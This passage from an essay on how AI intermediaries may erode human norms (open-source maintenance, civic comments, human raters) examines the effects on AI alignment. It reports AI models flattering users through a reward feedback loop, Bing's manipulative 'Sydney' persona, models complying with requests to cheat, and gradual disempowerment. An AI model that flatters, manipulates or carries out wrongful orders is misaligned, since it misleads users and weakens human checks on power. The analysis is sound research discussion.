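Maintainers also have to check what others send them. Before AI, the effort of writing code kept many careless contributors away. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) describes how AI reduces that effort and shifts quality control onto maintainers. Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week and needs an hour to check each proposed change. If she receives ten proposals and eight are good, she accepts eight. If AI raises the number to forty but only ten are good, she can check a quarter of them and will accept two or three. Some careful newcomers will wait weeks and may never try again.

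The extra work of reviewing other people's code had begun to reduce experienced programmers' own contributions before ChatGPT existed. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) studied projects after the 2021 release of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Occasional contributors made 43.5% more changes to the code, while core contributors made 19% fewer changes of their own and did 6.5% more reviewing. The drop in their own changes does not necessarily mean that core contributors were less willing to help, since someone had to check the occasional contributors' work.

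Using AI to review code as well as write it has not solved the problem. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, examined projects that adopted an AI reviewer from GitHub in 2025. People's proposals got through review faster, but projects received many more proposals and maintainers had more work. Over time, people sent fewer proposals, while bots continued to send more than before. Some people may have disliked being judged by a machine, as the weakly committed food bank volunteers apparently did, or they may have seen no point in competing with bots. Counts of proposals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

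The best-known case of overload is curl, a program for transferring data with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, offered rewards for reports of security flaws, and AI made it easy to submit plausible but bogus ones. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked only to some degree, and in January 2026 curl stopped offering rewards.

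ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* describes Stenberg's hope that people would keep reporting real flaws for free. Reports kept coming, and he writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that from about March 2026 the nonsense gave way to "high quality chaos". AI tools were improving at the same time, so the change does not show that unpaid reporters are more honest than paid ones. It suggests, however, that better AI may not reduce maintainers' workload, because they can dismiss a false report but have to fix a real flaw.

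Maintainers' own statements are the closest thing to evidence that their motivation has weakened. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) cites a post by Verschelde, who works on the game-making software Godot, calling AI-made submissions "increasingly draining and demoralizing". But a maintainer exhausted by bad submissions may still care about the people who use the software. To test whether AI-made submissions weaken motivation, researchers could filter them out for randomly chosen maintainers for several months, ask these maintainers throughout how much they want to continue, and see whether they return to writing code. Researchers should also follow those who quit, since a maintainer who leaves to start a new project still wants to contribute.

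### Letters, public comments and votes

Citizens also contribute when they write to a representative or comment on a proposed law, and officials have to read what they send. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019), Max Weiss describes using a program to write and submit 1,001 comments on a plan to change public health insurance in Idaho. These made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people did no better than chance at telling them from human comments.

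AI-written messages can also take up elected officials' time. In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) sent 32,398 emails, some written by people and others by the language model GPT-3, to about 7,100 American state legislators. Legislators answered the AI-written emails only about 2 percentage points less often. A reply is a weak sign of influence, but it shows that officials were spending time on constituents who did not exist.

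If officials come to suspect every well-written letter, people who write their own will have less influence and less reason to write. Officials could reduce this harm by judging comments on their facts and arguments instead of on how many people sent similar ones. Neither experiment tested whether citizens write less once they know machines are writing too.

An AI delegate would go further and take part in politics on a citizen's behalf. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo (2024) tested one ability such a delegate would need, which is predicting a person's political opinions. They trained language models on Brazilians' opinions about some policies, then had the models predict the same people's opinions about others. The predictions were more accurate than assuming that everyone agreed with their preferred candidate.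 But people sometimes change their minds when they hear from others, and a prediction based on their old opinions leaves that out. With AI delegates, neighbours would also no longer see each other take part, as happened with postal voting in Switzerland.

AI can instead help people deliberate for themselves. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues asked small groups in the United Kingdom to write down their opinions on political questions. An AI system drafted a statement that the whole group might support, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The members still supplied the opinions and criticism, although the AI took over the work of finding a compromise.

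In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave participants even more control. They set up online conversations between pairs of Americans who disagreed about gun control. In some pairs, one person had an AI assistant that suggested other ways to word a message before it was sent, such as restating the other person's point first or being more polite. The person could send, edit or ignore each suggestion. The assistant improved the tone and people's ratings of the conversation, and made them more willing to respect their opponents' right to hold and express their views. It did not change their opinions on gun control.

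This assistant supported people's decisions without replacing them, like the cars that braked but left the steering to their drivers. It may have taught people to listen or only made them sound as if they were listening. Researchers could test this by pairing the same people with a new opponent, without the assistant, and counting how often they restated the other person's point.

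## Which parts of AI alignment depend on human norms?

AI alignment depends on human norms in at least five ways. Developers need people to rate model answers honestly, and models learn values from what people write and do. Shared norms fill the gaps in instructions. People can refuse to carry out wrongful orders, and institutions respond to the public partly because they need willing people to run them. So far there is little evidence that AI is weakening these norms enough to harm alignment. But if machines take over people's work, people could lose the power to refuse orders or influence institutions even if their norms stay the same.

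The worry that AI could undermine its own alignment rests on a short argument:

1. Alignment methods use human norms as an input or a safeguard.
2. AI intermediaries weaken those norms.
3. So wide use of AI could weaken alignment.

Most current alignment methods use human norms, but not all of them depend on how people behave today. A model that learned its values from books printed in 1990 would not change if people became more selfish in 2030. A decline in prosocial behavior puts a method at risk only if the method keeps drawing on how people currently behave.

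The claim that AI weakens norms has less support. Experiments have found less effort, less turn-taking and harsher judgements, but mostly while people were using a machine or soon after, and few measured what people think they owe each other. Yasseri and colleagues likewise separate established effects from longer-term consequences that researchers have only proposed.

The conclusion also holds only if AI weakens the same norms that alignment relies on. Chatbots could make people less likely to say thank you without making paid raters less honest. Developers might notice the damage and correct for it. The argument therefore shows only that AI could weaken alignment, and the likelihood varies with how alignment depends on those norms.

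### Honest effort by people who rate answers

Many developers train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the main model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. This works only if raters read both answers and check the facts, even when nobody would notice if they didn't.

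Suppose Maria is paid to rate an AI's answers. She may take less care if she thinks only a program will see her work, or she may ask a chatbot to choose for her. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. Weakly committed food bank volunteers spent less time writing when an AI would judge their work, and people writing captions for ChatGPT to judge pasted in text twice as often as those writing for a graduate. Maria may react differently because she is judging the AI's work rather than having it judge hers.

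Random carelessness does limited harm. Suppose a careful rater picks the better of two answers 90% of the time, a careless one guesses, and the developer uses the majority choice of three raters. The majority is right 97% of the time if all three raters are careful, 90% if one is careless, and 70% if two are. The developer can make up for the guessing by hiring more raters, because random errors tend to cancel out. That doesn't work if the careless raters all take the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer or asking the same chatbot.

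### How flattery could feed on itself

Careful raters can also do harm if they prefer answers that flatter them. Gu and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Raters reward agreeable answers, so training produces more of them. Users then come to expect smooth replies even to blunt or self-serving requests, and reward those replies in turn.

A simplified model of training shows how the loop could grow. Let *p* be the share of comparisons in which people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. Each round of training changes the odds of a flattering answer as follows:

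new odds = old odds × *p* / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the model flatters users half the time at first, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 1, and people prefer flattery in 60% of comparisons (*p* = 60%). Each round then multiplies the odds by 1.5. The table compares this case with one where people also get used to flattery, so *p* rises by 5 percentage points after each round.

| Share of flattering answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
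|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's preference stays at 60% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Preference rises from 60% to 75% | 50% | 60% | 74% | 87% | 95% |

Flattery becomes common in both cases, so the loop doesn't require people to change. A mild preference for flattery is enough if developers keep training on it. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of such a preference, as their participants rated flattering replies more highly than critical ones. It is much less certain whether people's taste for flattery grows as they get more of it.

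Developers can break the loop by penalising flattery or by giving less weight to users' ratings. Gu and colleagues want them to go further and design models that support the norms people need with each other. Such a model would object to demeaning requests, avoid unearned praise and make clear when a person was taking over from the machine. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether this would protect norms between people. Developers would also have to accept lower ratings from users who prefer flattery.

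### Behaviour and text from which models learn values

Models can also learn from people's behaviour instead of their ratings, as in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what people value from what they do. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) applies this method to a version of *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen. Players from two cultural groups could help another cook, but helping took time they needed for their own orders. After a first round, players watched a bot that either helped or didn't, and the researchers then checked whether the players' own behaviour had changed. If a bot can change how people play, an AI that later learns from those people is partly learning from the bot.

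Something similar can happen with text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training material for later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 could produce a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it, so developers can correct such a problem once they see it. A gradual loss of ordinary kindness in the text they collect may be harder to notice. The decline of Stack Overflow also leaves them with less new text in which people help each other.

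Training can amplify a small change in behaviour. Suppose 55 out of 100 people share money equally, and a program copies whatever most people do. The program will always share equally, but if ten of those 55 people become selfish, it will stop doing so entirely. Language models are less crude because they can reproduce many kinds of behaviour depending on the prompt.

People might compensate by behaving better when they know a machine is learning from them. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, tested this with 322 students in Frankfurt. Both students in each pair earned the same number of points by doing five tedious tasks. One of them, the decider, then chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st on the decider's behalf. The pair was paid for one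 of the 30 choices, picked at random, and for the algorithm's choice.

The researchers varied who the algorithm would affect. The table covers only choices where one option was better for the decider and the other for her partner.

| What the decider knew about the algorithm | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| It would decide only for her own pair | 66% |
| It would also learn from her to decide for a future pair | 68% |
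| The same, and she would receive half of what the future decider got | 73% |
| The same, but she might receive half of what the future decider's partner got instead | 48% |
| It would decide only for her own pair, but the two might swap its payments | 58% |

Deciders did not become detectably more generous when they knew their choices would affect strangers. The groups were small, with 34 deciders each in the first two rows. Judging by the published margins of error, the true effect could range from about 10 percentage points fewer selfish choices to about 15 more.

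Selfish choices fell sharply, from 73% to 48%, when deciders could end up on the receiving end of the algorithm's decision for the future pair. This was partly self-interest. If a choice gives the decider *d* and her partner *r*, she can expect *d* from the choice itself and another *d* when the algorithm imitates it. She also gets half of either *d* or *r* from the future pair, with equal odds. That makes

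2*d* + (*d* + *r*) / 4,

so a purely selfish decider should give her partner's payoff a weight of one tenth. In fact, the weight that deciders gave it rose by 0.16 when they were better off than their partner and by 0.29 when they were worse off. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about their own position made deciders see the situation more broadly. Deciders in that group also took about 40% longer over each choice than those who were sure to receive the decider's share.

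AI models usually learn from many people, so each person's contribution matters little. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, a companion experiment by Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), tested what happens when people share responsibility for the training data. When interests conflicted, deciders who trained the algorithm alone made the selfish choice 66% of the time, compared with 80% for those who supplied half of the data and those who supplied only 1%. Sharing responsibility with one other person therefore seems to have given deciders enough of an excuse to be more selfish.

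Money does not explain the difference. Another group had sole responsibility for training an algorithm that decided only for strangers, so they gained nothing from how they trained it. They made the selfish choice 69% of the time, about as often as people who trained an algorithm for themselves. This group is also a useful check because both experiments used the same 34 people as their baseline, and if those people had been unusually generous, both results would have been distorted. The later journal version, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025), reports that the algorithms trained under shared responsibility favoured selfish decisions too.

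The deciders in these experiments all knew that an algorithm was learning from them, so the experiments can't show how people behave when they don't know this or have forgotten it. Most people who post online are probably in that position, and they don't need an excuse for ignoring a responsibility they aren't thinking about.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who were not. In five experiments, participants played the ultimatum game, in which they decided whether to accept a proposed split of money. Those who were training an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers, even when they could not benefit from the training themselves. They continued to do so when they played again and knew that nobody would use their choices for training. This stronger insistence on fairness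 is one of the few effects in this literature that continued after its cause was removed.

The two sets of results are compatible. Klockmann and colleagues' deciders could be generous only by giving up money for someone else, while Treiman and colleagues' participants gave up money to resist being treated unfairly. People may be more willing to teach a machine to treat them fairly than to teach it to be generous to others. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the sums in Treiman and colleagues' study were only $1 to $6, and Kool cautions that participants may not have been thinking about the future.

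A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports his caution. Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own offers. They could have earned more by teaching it to accept low offers, but they still rejected unfair ones, which suggests they were following their intuition.

### Shared norms that fill gaps in instructions

Suppose Tom tells his agent to book the building's common room for as many evenings as it can. A human assistant would leave some evenings for the neighbours without being told. The agent can do the same only if it knows what people in the building expect of each other.

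Economists call an agreement like Tom's an *incomplete contract*, because it doesn't say what to do in every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply this idea to AI, because developers can't write down everything they want from a system either. Contracts between people still work because law and culture fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can use the surrounding norms and institutions to fill the gaps in its instructions.

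An AI that does this needs norms to draw on. If every tenant's agent took all the evenings it could get, the tenants might come to see this as normal, and an agent that learned from recent bookings would treat it as acceptable. The nearest evidence is from the Bonn experiment, where people who thought others might be using AI guessed that the group considered smaller contributions appropriate. But Niszczota and Antoniou's participants still rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice, whether a person or a language model made it.

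The danger therefore depends partly on whether the agent learns from what people do or from what they think is right. If tenants hog the common room but agree that they shouldn't, an agent could still learn the better rule by asking them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, draws on *contractualism*, the view that an action is right if the people it affects could agree to the rule behind it. An AI guided by this view would depend less on current habits, since people can agree to a rule that few of them follow, but it would still depend on their willingness to look for terms that others could accept.

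### People who refuse wrongful orders

A ruler who wants to arrest his critics needs police officers who will do it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limits governments, because officers can refuse an order and a government risks its own security if it badly mistreats the people it recruits them from. Officials who apply the law also use their own judgement, which can soften a harsh rule.

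AI could remove this safeguard by replacing the officers or by making them less willing to refuse. Replacement is the more obvious danger. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, human agents refused requests to cheat far more often than language models from 2023 and 2024 did. If machines took over such work, people's norms could stay just as strong and still not stop an order, because people would no longer be the ones asked to carry it out.

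The evidence that AI makes people themselves less willing to refuse is much weaker. In a study by Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, participants punished wrongdoers less often after being treated unfairly by an AI than by a human. But giving up a small reward to punish a stranger in a game is very different from defying an employer or a commanding officer.

Some governments may see obedience as a reason to buy AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems their owners can control don't take bribes, build up their own power or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A government gets these traits together, so a system that benefited the public by ending petty corruption would also be less likely to object to an unjust order.

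### Institutions that need willing people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly than most AI researchers do. They apply it to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI systems, and mean how far each gives people what they want. People influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also just because institutions need them. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even its everyday functions rely on most people complying without force.

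There is a kind of reciprocity between citizens and the state. People pay taxes and follow rules more readily when they get something in return, and governments have reason to provide it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They expect governments to lose this reason as AI takes over the work, and call this process *gradual disempowerment*. It can happen even if no AI system disobeys anyone, as long as companies and governments keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option.

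People could lose much of their bargaining power if AI did most of the work. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate, and a strike stops half of all paid work. The government would lose at least 30% of its revenue. If wages made up only 10% of income, the same strike might reduce revenue by 5%, and the government could more easily ignore the strikers.

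Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. But Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. This suggests that norms and institutions can keep a government responsive even when it needs less money from its citizens, at least for some decades. Norway still needs its people to work, however, and a highly automated state might not.

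*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose their influence. A society in which many people were losing their income and political voice might not provide the stability and investment that AI development needs. The upheaval could slow AI development or lead people to resist while they still had the power to do so.

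Kulveit and colleagues rely on history and reasoning about incentives, since nobody can yet observe a state that no longer needs its people. They suggest watching for early signs, such as a rise in the share of economic output produced by AI or of major company decisions made mainly by AI. These signs would show people losing influence, but researchers would have to measure separately whether people were also becoming less willing to take part in public life.

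### Could something else replace the norms?

Developers can train models on written principles or older text, which would protect the models against a decline in people's present behaviour. Klockmann and colleagues recommend explicit ethical rules instead of adding up what people do. A developer could, for example, have a model check its own answers against a rule that forbids flattery. Training on these sources addresses most of the concern about behaviour and text, and reduces the need for human raters.

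Written principles are less useful for filling gaps in instructions, because they have gaps too. For example, "be fair to the neighbours" doesn't specify how many evenings Tom may book. Older text also offers little guidance on new questions, such as whether it is rude to send an agent to a tenants' meeting, and it preserves old prejudices along with old courtesies. Neither principles nor old text would restore people's power to refuse orders or influence the state.

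Law can replace some norms. It can fill gaps in instructions: courts already supply missing terms in contracts, and tenants could limit everyone to two evenings a week. It can also help with wrongful orders, and many countries require soldiers to disobey clearly unlawful ones. A legislature could reserve important public jobs for people, for example by requiring a person to approve every arrest. Law does little for honest rating, since an inspector can't easily tell whether Maria thought carefully before choosing an answer. A penalty for careless rating might even lead her to do only what the inspector could check.

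Laws also depend on the people who write, interpret and enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may take over much of this work, and that using the state to protect people makes them more dependent on it. For example, if AI did most paid work and everyone lived on government payments, the state would gain more power over its citizens when it needed them least.

*AI agents that refuse wrongful orders* would directly address one of the five worries. Some recent models have behaved far better in tests than the ones Köbis and colleagues studied. But an agent that refuses more often than a person isn't necessarily a better safeguard. Suppose an unjust order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each refuses with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Suppose instead that 20 copies of one AI model replace the officials.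 The model refuses 30% of such orders, six times as often as an official, but all the copies decide alike, so the order goes through 70% of the time.

The model would have to refuse about 64% of unjust orders to be as good a safeguard as the 20 officials. This example overstates the protection the officials provide, because a government can replace one person who refuses, and people often obey when they see others obeying. Still, it shows why several independently trained models might be safer than many copies of one. It also matters who decides what the model refuses, because a government that controlled the training could remove the refusals it didn't like more easily than it could change the consciences of 20 people.

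*Norms have adapted to earlier technologies*, and they may adapt to AI. People have learned to distrust spam, and Yasseri and colleagues review research going back to the 1990s which found that people apply norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Raters could develop professional standards, tenants could agree on what their agents may do, and people could come to see flattery from a chatbot as a fault. Such changes could help keep ratings honest, improve the behaviour that models learn from and fill gaps in instructions.

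Kulveit and colleagues reply that societies adapted to earlier dangers slowly and painfully, and that AI may create new ones faster than people can learn to handle them. They also argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left other work that only people could do. If AI eventually does nearly all the work, a strong norm of refusing unjust orders will protect people only where some of them still hold the jobs in which they would be given such orders.
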